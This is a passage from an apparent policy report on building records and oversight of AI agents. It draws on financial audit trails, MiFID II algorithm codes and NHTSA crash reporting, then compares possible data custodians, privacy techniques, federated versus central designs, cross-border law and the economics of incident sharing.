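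In April 2026 the SEC opened a review that asked whether it needed the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) at all. FINRA (2026), the self-regulatory body for US brokers, replied that the system plays an essential role in overseeing the markets. SIFMA, a trade group for brokers and banks, has long complained about privacy risks and overspending, but in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* it asks for the SEC to take over the system and for Congress to pay for it.

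In a plan published on 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed much the same. It would repeal the 2012 rule, take over the database from the 29 exchanges and associations, and fund it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would still report substantially the same trade data, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), and the public can comment until 25 January 2027. Sixteen years after the first proposal, the SEC is mostly satisfied with what the database collects but is still deciding who should run it and pay for it. Planners of a similar system for AI agents should probably settle those two questions early and treat the first cost estimate as a minimum.

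### Codes for trading algorithms

An account number shows who traded but not which software made the decision. Since January 2018, the European Union's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, has required trading firms to flag orders generated by an algorithm and give a code identifying the algorithm. The records list the person or algorithm that decided to trade separately from the one that decided how to carry out the order. If a similar rule had covered the E-mini market in 2010, and a manager had decided on the sale, the record would have identified the manager in one field and the selling program in the other.

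Labeling each order with a code for the program that placed it is close to what researchers propose for AI agents. The codes make it easier to trace a run of strange orders to one program inside a firm, but they are less useful for finding faults that many firms share. Each firm assigns its own codes, so if 200 firms rent the same trading software, a regulator may see 200 unrelated codes. Chan and colleagues suggest an agent identifier that passes on the model developer's own code, which would avoid this problem.

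### Crash reports for automated cars

Since 2021, the US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required named companies to report crashes under its Standing General Order. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving within set conditions, as in a robotaxi, and Level 2 systems, which control steering and speed but require a human driver to pay attention throughout. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

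NHTSA last amended the order in April 2025, with effect from 16 June that year. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current duties:

| | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Report within five days | A death, a trip to hospital, an opened air bag, a towed vehicle, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | The same, except for towed vehicles |
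| Report by the 15th of the next month | Other crashes with property damage, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car hit something | Nothing further |
| Expected crashes reported per year | 5,425 | 3,704 |

The amendment dropped a one-day deadline for some reports, most duplicate reports, and the monthly forms that companies filed when they had nothing to report. NHTSA expects companies to spend about 19,200 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,300.

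The $1,000 damage threshold for reporting excludes many cases in which another driver bumped into a stationary robotaxi. It could also hide a fault, such as a software update that made robotaxis brake for no reason. If other cars then hit them from behind at low speed, each crash might cause too little damage to report. NHTSA accepts that automated technology can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary, but says minor collisions have rarely given it anything to act on.

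A carmaker or robotaxi operator has to report to NHTSA only the crashes it hears about. Robotaxis have many sensors and usually send detailed records to their operator. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and some send the manufacturer little or nothing. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with better telemetry may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them.

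Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. Suppose maker A's cars drive 100 million miles with Level 2 switched on, maker B's drive 50 million, and each maker's cars have 100 reportable crashes. A's cars transmit data after nearly every crash, so A learns of 95. B relies on owners' complaints and learns of 30. The published files would show about three times as many crashes for A, although B's cars crash twice as often per mile.

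In 2026, NHTSA refused commenters' requests to add mileage to its crash-reporting order because the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. The agency can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. It also refused to add near misses because of the extra work for companies. It rejected independent checks because they would delay reports, and instead compares reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints.

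This is a reasonable choice for early warning. One clear report can be enough to start an investigation, and NHTSA says that Level 2 reports have informed many investigations. But the reports are poorly suited to calibrating a simulation or deciding which system is safest. They also don't give a reliable trend, because a drop in reports after June 2025 could come from safer cars or from the new threshold.

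The public data has further gaps because companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the version of the automation software, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. An outside researcher would need all three to find out whether one software version had caused a group of crashes.

Incident reports for AI agents would probably have the same bias. A company that runs its agents on its own servers and keeps full logs is in a similar position to a robotaxi operator. The developer of a model that people download and run at home knows even less about incidents than the maker of a private car. If both had to report the incidents they knew about, the company with the logs would look worse.

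### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

Trading and driving are in some ways unusually easy to record:

| | E-minis in 2010 | Cars under NHTSA's order | General AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where activity takes place | One electronic exchange | Public roads in the United States | Any website, service or private computer |
| Who supplies the records | The exchange | 106 named companies | Whichever companies choose to, in most cases |
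| What one record covers | One trade | One crash | No agreed unit |
| What identifies the participant | An account number on each side | A vehicle identification number | Sometimes a signature, usually for a whole company |
| Who can stop a dangerous pattern | The exchange, for everyone at once | NHTSA, through recalls | Each company, for its own agents or website |

An exchange has members and can refuse orders from anyone who doesn't follow its rules, so every E-mini trade already had an account number when researchers needed one. A travel website, however, has to serve the public and often can't tell whether a visitor is an AI agent.

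Markets also limit what participants can do. An E-mini trader can offer to buy or sell a number of contracts at a given price, accept someone else's offer, or change or cancel an order. Because these options are few, a short record describes each trade fully, and a simulation with random traders can resemble the real market. But Ana's agent can read her calendar, compare fares, write to a hotel or start other agents. The meaning of each step depends on what she asked for, so a simulation that chose these actions at random would look nothing like a working agent.

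Sorting agents by behaviour, as Kirilenko and colleagues sorted trading accounts, would be hard for the same reason. They could use a trader's position, a single number that rises with each purchase and falls with each sale. Agents have no equivalent measure across different tasks. Within travel, a researcher could use the share of searches that end in a purchase or the time between retries, but only with an identifier that stays the same across airlines.

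A crash is also easier to notice than most mistakes by agents. Nobody may ever find out if Ana's agent pays €20 too much, but a crash leaves damaged property and often a police report, so NHTSA has some chance of catching a company that fails to report one.

The comparison works better for agents that trade shares or move money between banks. They act through systems that already have accounts, a limited set of transactions and members who must follow rules. Regulators could add a code for the agent's model to the transaction records without building a new network to collect them. They would still see only the agent's last step, and would need the deployer's log to learn why the agent took it.

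## Who would hold the data

A regulator who wanted to know why Ana's agent bought an October flight would need the start-up's log. To study how one agent's failure spreads to others, the regulator would need records from hundreds of companies. A custodian stores such records and decides who may see them. The table compares nine possible custodians.

| Custodian | What it can see | What it can compel | Whom it answers to | How it could misuse the data | What a breach would expose |
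|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Model calls from many customers | What its terms of service require | Shareholders, customers, regulators | Copying customers' products | Prompts from thousands of businesses |
| Deployer | Whole tasks, but only its own agents' | What its contracts require | Users, shareholders, regulators | Steering users or selling their profiles | Its users' full histories |
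| Tool provider or payment company | Requests or charges from many deployers' agents | Identification, as a condition of access | Customers, shareholders, regulators | Charging agents more, or favouring a partner's agents | Purchases and accounts, without the reasons for them |
| Compute provider | Customers' identities, bills and computing use | Identification, as a condition of service | Customers, shareholders, regulators | Watching competitors grow | Who runs large systems, and perhaps their contents |
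| Government | Whatever the law lets it collect | Registration, reports and inspections | Courts, the legislature, voters | Surveillance and pressure on critics | With central collection, every company's records |
| Industry exchange | Members' reports | What members have agreed to | Its members | Protecting members from embarrassment | Weaknesses that members haven't yet fixed |
| Outside investigator | One event, in depth | What its agreement or a law allows | Whoever appoints it | Softening findings to get invited back | One company's transcripts and trade secrets |
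| University or statistical office | Samples and totals | Universities, usually nothing; statistical offices, answers to surveys | Funders, or the legislature | Publishing figures that identify a company | Survey answers and samples |
| Data trust | Records that its members control | What its members could demand themselves | Its members and the courts | Approving requests from whoever pays | Its members' combined histories |

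### What each company could contribute

If an unknown agent floods an airline's website with searches, the developer of the agent's model might be able to identify the agent's owner. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a method in which the airline places text where it expects the agent to read it and records the short period in which that happens. The developer can then search its logs for a session that matches the text and time, and find the customer account behind it. The owner doesn't have to cooperate or know about the request. To prevent abuse, the developer would accept requests only from parties with a legitimate reason, and would limit and record those requests. The method fails if the developer keeps no logs or the owner runs the model privately.

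Developers can also limit what their own staff see. When Anthropic studied tool calls, privacy rules prevented its researchers from reading the data, so they had the company's model classify it. This protected customers' privacy, but it meant the researchers couldn't check the classifications by hand.

A deployer has the fullest record of each task, but it may not know about all of its own agents. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites a survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents on their systems, while only about a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old ones. A company that sells control tools commissioned the survey, so the figures are rough. The paper proposes an internal register that gives every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. An agent whose owner had changed jobs would then stop on its expiry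 date unless somebody renewed it. Monitoring software, rather than the agent itself, would write the activity record.

Many deployers already buy software that records what their agents do. According to *KYA* (2026), the records are for the operator's internal audits, and outsiders can't verify them. *KYA* promotes a rival kind of tool, but the criticism is plausible because a deployer that controls both the log and the signing key can rewrite the log.

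Payment companies see much less of each task but deal with many deployers. A card network could notice that refunds had risen at hundreds of travel companies before any one of them saw more than a few complaints, but it wouldn't know that the cause was agents misreading dates. Companies such as Cloudflare have a similar view of web requests.

Tool providers could also make logging a condition of access. For example, a bank might accept agents only from deployers it trusts. Chan and colleagues warn that users might feel forced to choose a trusted deployer even if it recorded far more data than it needed or served them badly. They suggest limiting these conditions to risky tools, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens.

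### Open models and cloud companies

When a developer releases a model openly, other companies can run it without sending the developer any calls. Stein and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which hosts a model by the French developer Mistral on its servers. If the start-up used that service, Microsoft would receive the 40 calls from Ana's booking and Mistral would not. If the start-up rented servers and ran the model itself, only the start-up would have the text. If Ana ran the agent on her own computer, no company would have the planning steps. Stein and colleagues expect data from private machines to be hard to collect at scale, because each host is small and there could be very many of them.

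Compute providers could recover some of this information when people rent machines. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that these companies help enforce rules on the most advanced AI by protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers report, and cutting off customers who break the rules. They compare the providers to banks, which check customers' identities and report suspicious payments.

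Compute providers already hold identity and billing records and basic data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues conclude that this information is probably enough to distinguish training a large model from running one, and to estimate how much computing a customer has used. Identifying the model or its training data would require access to the customer's code and data.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, show that an observer can usually tell what kind of work a chip is doing from its power use alone. They put a probe on the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second traces at ten million measurements a second. The chip ran 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from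 its training data. An inspector could use something similar to check what a cloud company reports about its customers without reading any text.

Total token use doesn't show whether a customer is running agents or chatbots. If the start-up's rented servers process a billion tokens a day, that could be 10,000 bookings by an agent at 100,000 tokens each or a million chats at 1,000 tokens each. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that a compute provider that notices a large deployment of agents could ask the customer to prove that it has identifiers, logs or monitoring in place. This would miss small deployments, including a single agent with access to a large bank account.

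Customers could also split their work among several cloud companies so that no single company sees a large deployment. Heim and colleagues recommend common reporting rules and combined records to prevent this. They consider spot checks sufficient for low-risk customers.

Confidential computing limits what a compute provider can see by keeping data encrypted even from the owner of the machine. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already sell it, according to *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026). The same technology might eventually let customers prove facts about their systems without handing over the contents. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) applies this idea to agents and calls for records that let an auditor verify which model and tools an agent used without seeing private data.

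A 2023 US executive order was a step towards using compute providers in this way. It led to plans for US cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Expanding this role warrants caution. Chan and colleagues point out that a handful of companies dominate cloud computing, so monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. Several of these companies also sell AI models and agents. If the start-up rented servers from one of them, that company could learn how quickly a competitor was growing.

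### What governments could provide or demand

A government could keep a register of agents, as in China's identity code scheme and the proposed registry at the US Federal Trade Commission. Alternatively, it could leave the logs with companies and inspect them on request, or collect the data itself.

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Alan Chan, who also led the work on visibility, doubts that governments need to build much of this infrastructure. Chan divides it by purpose. Companies have good reasons to build tools that help users control agents, such as spending limits and undo functions, because people won't buy agents they can't control. They also gain from systems that help agents deal with websites and each other. But companies have much weaker reasons to build systems that monitor risks across many agents, because hardly anyone chooses an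 AI travel agent for its effect on the stability of the whole travel market.

One such system would be federated monitoring, in which companies contribute anonymised data about their agents' behaviour and someone checks it for signs of large-scale failure. Chan compares this to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which monitors risks across the US financial system. The United States created that council only after the 2008 financial crisis, and introduced standard trading pauses only after the 1987 stock market crash. Chan thinks that competition could keep AI companies from sharing enough information to avoid a similar crisis, and that independent researchers might not get access to the data the companies do collect.

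The only task that Chan thinks clearly requires government is giving agents' counterparties a way to check official IDs. For the rest, Chan recommends that existing agencies gather information first:

- Consumer protection agencies could test whether users can control new agents, and whether websites and protocols treat different companies' agents fairly.
- Cybersecurity agencies could help organisations find weaknesses in how they use agents.
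- Statistical agencies could measure how many businesses use agents in each industry.
- Agencies responsible for power, water and other critical infrastructure could find out where agents operate in it.

If these agencies found serious problems, governments could regulate companies, bring them together to write standards, or set up a trusted institution. Chan's caution makes sense for payment permissions and communication protocols, which companies are already building. It is less convincing for records of how agents at different companies interact. By Chan's own account, companies have little reason to provide these records, and a regulator can't wait for evidence of a problem that only the records would reveal.

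European regulators already have strong powers to inspect AI systems. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that national authorities can enter business premises, inspect without warning, and obtain products to take apart. The European Commission's AI Office has similar powers over developers of the most capable general-purpose models. But *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that neither the EU AI Act nor the main international standard for managing AI specifies a log for an agent's session. An inspector who asked 50 companies for logs might therefore receive 50 different formats.

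Gardhouse and colleagues mainly criticise when regulators receive information. Companies provide most of it before a system goes on sale and can usually meet later duties with periodic reports. Suppose reports are due every six months, and the day after one arrives, a model update causes an agent to start booking trips for the wrong month. The regulator's latest report would describe the system before the update, and the next might not arrive for almost six months. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to have a continuing view of what agents do in practice. As a start, they would have the AI Office or another central body pool information that the Act already requires.

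Even if all of that information were pooled, there would be gaps, because companies that only supply tools for agents are mostly outside the Act's main categories. The airline and the fare-comparison service would have few obligations to the AI Office. The Office may write model contracts to help companies share information with their suppliers, but nobody would have to use them.

Staffing is another constraint. The AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025, and only some of them worked on safety or enforcement. METR, which focuses on dangerous abilities of AI agents, had 30. Gardhouse and colleagues report that senior technical jobs paid between $52,000 and $109,000 at the AI Office, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 at METR. A continuous feed of data from thousands of deployers would be little use without people to build and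 run the software that analyses it.

Central collection would give a government an unusually detailed record of its citizens' lives. Officials today might have to approach Ana's bank, airline and employer to learn about her trip. With a central store of agents' logs, they could find her request, calendar and rejected flights in one place. Chan expects that some people would refuse to use government-built systems for fear of surveillance or censorship.

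The proposed limits are meant to keep data on ordinary personal use from the government. Chan and colleagues would match the amount of data to the risk, give business use priority over personal use, and tell the public more about what governments request. They cite the CFTC, the US futures regulator, which collects identifying information on traders whose activity exceeds a set threshold. It needs names to add up one trader's holdings across accounts and brokers. A similar threshold for agents might cover a company whose agents move millions of euros a day but not someone whose agent buys a flight.

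Thresholds are easier to justify than to maintain, because a government that already has the database can lower them after a scandal or an attack. Leaving the records with companies gives stronger protection, because officials would have to request them and a court could refuse.

### Outside organisations

**An industry exchange.** The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect incident reports from its members. Its parent, the Open Secure AI Alliance, is a Linux Foundation project. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invites industry, researchers and governments to join. The draft calls for independent governance with representatives from across the AI industry, so that no single company controls the findings. The announcement doesn't name a funding source. SAFE could demand only what members had agreed to supply, and it couldn't fine a company for withholding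 information.

An Nvidia executive told Axios that the software around the model acts as a flight recorder because it can observe everything the agent does. That would make deployers and makers of this software especially valuable members of the Open Secure AI Alliance. But Cawley (2026), in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not part of the alliance at its launch in July. Nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' survey depended on those three companies' models. SecurityWeek reported that Amazon and Visa joined later, which could add a cloud company's and a payment company's view.

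The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, describes a looser arrangement in which companies voluntarily share information with each other or with a government. Chan notes that the Forum has already organised such an agreement among frontier companies. Voluntary sharing suits warnings about a new type of attack, but companies that choose what to share are unlikely to supply regular, comparable data.

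**An independent investigator.** METR examined OpenAI's agents by invitation, on terms the company had agreed to. By contrast, a government appoints and funds a transport safety board, and the law lets the board demand evidence. Stein and colleagues note that such boards have sharply reduced transport deaths, though only in high-income countries. A board for AI agents could obtain the start-up's and the airline's logs after a serious event, but it would start work too late to watch for unusual patterns.

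**A university or statistical office.** Universities appoint their own researchers, who mostly depend on grants and can rarely demand anything from a company. Stein and colleagues describe workarounds, such as asking users to donate their conversations or buying estimates of website traffic. Researchers who probe AI systems for faults may also face legal risks. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes legal wording that developers could use to protect good-faith research. It also proposes a standard report form and a central organisation to pass reports to the relevant companies.

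Governments appoint and fund statistical offices, and some of these offices can require businesses to answer surveys. The offices normally publish only totals and keep individual answers away from enforcement agencies, so a company risks less by answering truthfully. A statistical office would be a good custodian for figures such as the number of tasks completed in each industry, but its surveys would be too slow to detect a price spiral that lasts 20 minutes.

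Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor unless the monitors have an incentive to do it well. Public funding removes that problem but leaves others, such as the conflicts that have sometimes arisen between companies' commercial interests and public safety where governments promised companies full confidentiality.

In a **data trust**, people give trustees the power to manage their data, and the trustees have a duty to act in those people's interests. Ana and 200,000 other travellers might let trustees decide which researchers could use their agents' records. Chan and colleagues suggest that others explore data trusts as one way to prevent abuse of agents' logs.

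Members could elect the trustees, or a court or the trust's founders could appoint them. Members, grants or the researchers who use the data could fund the trust, although charging researchers would give the trustees a reason to approve too many requests. A trust could demand only what its members could demand themselves. EU data-protection law lets Ana ask the start-up for a copy of her personal data, and trustees could perhaps do this for all their members together. They couldn't obtain the records of agents that work inside a bank. People who join might use agents differently from people who don't, so a trust's data would be more useful for finding examples than for estimating totals.

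### How much detail, and how many records

A custodian doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and locking it away. Chan and colleagues describe two settings that it can adjust separately. Granularity is the amount of detail: totals only, individual records without names, or records that identify people. Quantity is how many of those records someone can reach: all of them, those that match an approved search, or specific ones that the person has justified requesting. Applied to travel agents, the combinations could look like this:

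| | All records | Approved searches | Specific records on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals | Failed searches at every airline, for every hour | Failed searches among agents that use one model version | One start-up's error count for one week |
| Individual records without names | Every search, with a random code for each agent | Every task with more than 50 searches | The 68 records of one faulty booking |
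| Records that identify people | Every booking, with the traveller's name | Travellers whose agents misread a date, so that someone can warn them | Ana's records, for an investigation of her complaint |

Chan and colleagues recommend giving each user of the data only the detail and the records their purpose requires. An economist who studies how quickly agents spread through the travel industry needs only totals. Someone who builds a simulation also needs a sample of whole tasks without names. Police who investigate a scam need names, but only for the suspects, and an outside adjudicator could decide whether the police's reasons are good enough. A full record of every named traveller's bookings is the hardest to justify, and hardly any research in this field would require it.

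Removing names doesn't make a record anonymous. Ana may be the only person who flew from Lisbon to Oslo on 5 October and back on 5 December for €284.60, so anyone who knew those dates could recognise her and read the rest of her log.

Totals can leak information too. Suppose the custodian publishes that ten start-ups' agents made 48,200 searches on Monday. If a competitor then asks for the total without Ana's start-up and gets 45,100, it knows her start-up's agents made 3,100 searches. A custodian can refuse requests that overlap in this way, but only if it keeps track of earlier ones.

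Another protection, differential privacy, adds random noise to each answer. If one record can change a total by at most Δ, a common version uses noise with a standard deviation of √2 × Δ/*ε*, where a smaller *ε* gives stronger privacy. One booking changes a count of bookings by 1, so with *ε* at 0.1 the standard deviation is about 14. That much noise is enough to hide whether Ana's booking is in the data, but it makes no practical difference to a total of 48,200. It wouldn't hide the start-up's 3,100 searches, because protecting a whole company takes far more noise than protecting one booking.

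### Central and federated designs

In a central design, companies send their records to one database. The Consolidated Audit Trail for US stock trading works this way. In a federated design, each company keeps its records and the questions travel instead:

1. A researcher writes a query, such as a program that counts the counterparties of each agent.
2. An approving body checks the purpose, and whether the answer could expose a person or a company.
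3. Every company runs the same program on its own records.
4. Each company returns only its totals, if necessary with noise.
5. A coordinator combines them.

This works well for questions about one company at a time, such as how long agents wait before they retry a search. The interaction network is harder, because each link involves two agents and often two companies.

The uneven network described earlier has 1,000 hubs with 31 links each and 9,000 agents with one link each. The link counts add up to 40,000 (*S*₁), and their squares add up to 970,000 (*S*₂). If a failure has a 0.2 chance of crossing a link, each failure causes *R* = 0.2 × (*S*₂ − *S*₁) / *S*₁ = 4.65 others. The federated design calculates *R* correctly if, for each agent, a single company holds the full link count.

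Now suppose that the hubs keep no logs of their own and the records of each hub's 31 links are split among eight companies. Seven companies have records of four links each, and one has records of three. If each company squares its own count before reporting it, a hub contributes 7 × 4² + 3² = 121 to *S*₂ instead of 31² = 961. Every company has reported honestly and *S*₁ is still correct, but *S*₂ falls to 130,000 and *R* to 0.45, so the regulator would conclude that every cascade soon dies out.

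To avoid this error, the companies would have to report their partial counts under a common identifier for each hub, so the coordinator could add the counts before squaring the total. Cryptographic methods can add the counts without revealing each company's figure, but the companies must still agree on which hub they are counting. A federated design therefore needs shared identifiers almost as much as a central one does.

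Closed groups cause a similar problem. Suppose three agents at three companies all deal with each other. Each company sees its own agent's two links but not the link between the other two agents, so none can tell from its own log that the three form a closed group. This matters because such groups can contain a cascade. A single search of a central database would find the group.

Tracing a failure from agent to agent is also slower. The investigator has to ask the first company where the failure went next, then ask the second, and so on. If a failure passed through five companies and each request took two days to approve, the investigation would last ten days. Standing approval for certain searches could cut that to minutes, but it would weaken the check on misuse.

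Adding noise works poorly when a network has very large hubs. In the uneven network, one agent's entry can change *S*₂ by up to 961. With *ε* at 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 13,600, or 1.4% of the true total. But one agent on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, had 16,879 links, which would contribute about 285 million to *S*₂. Hiding whether that agent was in the data would take noise with a standard deviation of about 4 billion, which would hide everything else too. The largest hubs are usually services rather than people, so it seems reasonable to publish their link counts without noise and protect only the smaller agents.

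The two designs also differ in how much a breach would expose. Suppose 100 companies hold equal shares of the records, and each has a 2% chance of a breach in a given year, independently of the others. There is an 87% chance that at least one company suffers a breach, but each breach exposes only 1% of the records. A breach of a central database with the same 2% risk would expose all of them. On average, both designs expose 2% of the records a year, although the operator of a central database might be able to afford better security. But companies would probably keep their own logs as well, so the central copy would add to the existing risk instead of replacing it. It would also be worth more to a thief, because it would already link each person's records from different companies.

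A federated design depends more on companies' honesty. The start-up could remove the embarrassing bookings from its log before running an approved query. An inspector could catch some of this by comparing the log with hashes the start-up had deposited elsewhere, or by visiting occasionally.

A mixed design looks most suitable for a simulation of many agents. Companies would send a central index only a code for each agent, the time of each interaction and whether it succeeded. Prompts, prices and names would stay in the companies' own logs, where approved queries could still reach them. At 100 bytes an entry, a billion interactions a day would add about 100 GB a day, which is cheap to store. The index could show hubs, closed groups and the path of a failure. Companies could give users' agents new codes every month, while services kept theirs, to make it harder to follow one person for long.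 The index would still reveal which companies do business with each other, so its custodian would need to limit access strictly, and competitors shouldn't run it.

### When records cross borders

Suppose Ana's start-up is in Lisbon, the airline in Oslo and the AI company in California. EU data-protection law also applies in Norway, so the start-up and the airline follow the same rules. To send personal data to California, the start-up needs a further legal basis, such as a finding that the recipient will protect the data adequately or a contract with approved terms.

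Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a suitable warrant or order can require a US company to hand over data it controls, even if the servers are abroad. EU law restricts when a company may give personal data to a foreign authority. A US cloud company that stored the start-up's logs in Ireland could therefore receive a US order that it couldn't obey without risking a violation of EU law.

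*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction and ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to observe a system and act on it. The paper is about data centres and networks, but the distinction fits telemetry well. The EU AI Act applies to companies anywhere that put AI systems on the EU market, so a European regulator may have a legal right to information from the Californian company. But if that company holds the only log and employs the only staff who can interpret it, the regulator still depends on its cooperation.

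Federated queries would avoid some of these conflicts. Authorities in each country could approve the same program, run it on local records and exchange only the totals, as the central banks in Anand and colleagues' study did. Those totals would be enough to compare how often agents retry failed searches in Portugal and Norway.

Besides mapping links that cross a border, someone would have to match the start-up's record of an interaction with the airline's. Even if a code replaced Ana's name, the code can still count as personal data under EU law for anyone with a realistic way to connect it to her, and the start-up has her name in its files. An international index of agents' interactions would therefore need an agreement on who may hold those codes and which authorities may ask for the names behind them. Without that agreement, each country could have a good map of its own agents but know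 very little about the foreign models and services they depend on.

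## What makes companies share data or withhold it

Most custodians would depend on data that companies share by choice or because the law requires it. A small model with invented numbers helps explain why many companies choose not to share data.

Suppose 20 travel companies run AI agents, and each has learned one lesson that the others haven't, such as that a certain airline's website makes agents misread dates. A company that reports its lesson loses 3 units in staff time, legal risk and embarrassment, and each of the other 19 gains 0.5. If all 20 report, each company gains 9.5 from the others' lessons and loses 3 by reporting its own, for a net gain of 6.5. But a company that keeps quiet while the others report gains the full 9.5. Whatever the others do, each company is better off by 3 if it doesn't report, so nobody reports.

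An exchange could change this by showing reports only to companies that contribute their own. A company would then gain by joining once seven others share, because their reports are worth 3.5 to it (7 × 0.5) and its cost is 3. The first few members would lose by joining, so an organiser would have to recruit about eight companies at once. If the exchange published enough of each report to give everyone 80% of its value, members would gain only an extra 0.1 per report. A company would then need more than 30 others to share before it covered its cost, and with only 19 others, none would join.

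If companies have a legal duty to report and a regulator catches one in ten that fail to, the penalty must exceed 30 to outweigh the reporting cost of 3. A safe harbour might reduce that cost to 1, in which case the penalty would need to exceed only 10.

| What makes a company report | Reporting costs 3 | Reporting costs 2 | Reporting costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports, open to everyone | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
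| Members-only exchange | 7 others share | 5 others share | 3 others share |
| Exchange that publishes 80% of the value | Impossible with 20 companies | Impossible with 20 companies | 11 others share |
| Legal duty with a one-in-ten chance of detection | Penalty above 30 | Penalty above 20 | Penalty above 10 |

The proposed industry exchange SAFE would publish many of its findings but has no safe harbour, so it is most like the third row with a cost of 3.

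### Why competitors might share anyway

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) reached an even more pessimistic result in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*. In their model, two companies defending against hackers each decide how much to spend on security and how much of their knowledge to share. Sharing has no direct cost, yet in the only stable outcome, neither company shares. If one shares more, the other can spend less on its own security, and then has less to offer in return.

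Both companies would still gain if somebody made them share. In one of the paper's examples, a company that spends *x* and receives *y* from the other has a 1/((*x* + 1)(*y* + 1)) chance of a breach. If a breach costs 100 and the companies don't share, each does best by spending 9, which leaves a 10% chance of a breach and a total expected cost of 9 + 10 = 19. If both have to share three-quarters of what they learn, each spends only 4, the chance of a breach falls to 5%, and the total expected cost falls to 9. In another example, the companies cut their spending so far that breaches become slightly more likely, but each still saves money overall.

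Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member of an exchange for the other members' actual losses, minus the losses expected if everyone shared fully. Each company would then care about the others' losses as much as its own. But someone would have to audit the losses and work out in advance what full sharing would achieve.

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models how competitors decide what to share. In the model, customers have more confidence in a company that cooperates with its competitors on security, and sharing also softens price competition. Companies therefore share some information voluntarily. They never share all of it, because the damage from possible leaks grows at an increasing rate as they share more. Companies share more if they are large or if their products are close substitutes. But if one company's efforts don't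 increase demand for the other's product, neither shares anything.

AI travel agents may well meet that condition, because customers who hear about one company's wrong bookings could lose trust in all such agents. Sean McGregor, who launched a public database of AI incidents, argues similarly in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one causes.

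### A free exchange that lost most of its members

The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme lets companies and agencies exchange technical details of cyberattacks automatically and for free. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects those who share. Its provisions include an antitrust exemption, confidential treatment and protection of attorney-client privilege, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*.

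Even so, the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024, according to *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG). One company that joined in March 2024 supplied 89% of that year's data in the collection open to all participants. The inspector general criticised CISA, which runs the programme, for doing too little to recruit members. Participants who gave their views found the programme useful, but only 10 of the 135 asked had replied. An earlier report, DHS OIG (2022), found limited progress in improving the quality of the information, even though participation was growing at the time.

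Legal protection was therefore not enough to keep companies in the programme. The effect of removing it is harder to judge. The law lapsed on 1 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins*, 2025). Congress restored it that November and has since extended it only for short periods. CyberScoop's *CISA’s expiration leaves a dangerous void in US cyber collaboration*, an opinion piece by a security company's head of public policy, claims without naming a source that sharing through formal channels fell by more than 70% in the weeks after the lapse. The programme's volume had already fallen by 92% between 2021 and 2022, while the law was in force, largely because one federal participant stopped contributing. A 70% fall could likewise have come from a few large contributors stopping.

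*Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the law's protection now runs only until 11 December 2026. Industry groups want it to last until 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. A company deciding whether to build a reporting system can't rely much on a protection that may expire within weeks.

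### What a report can cost

**Lawsuits.** Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that incident reporting could expose AI companies to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, argued that it would reduce this risk. A company that had reported incidents and learned from those of others would have evidence that it acted reasonably. Who is right probably depends on what the company did next. If the start-up reported the date error in March and fixed it, the report would help its defence, but if the same error cost somebody money in June, the report would prove that the start-up had known about it.

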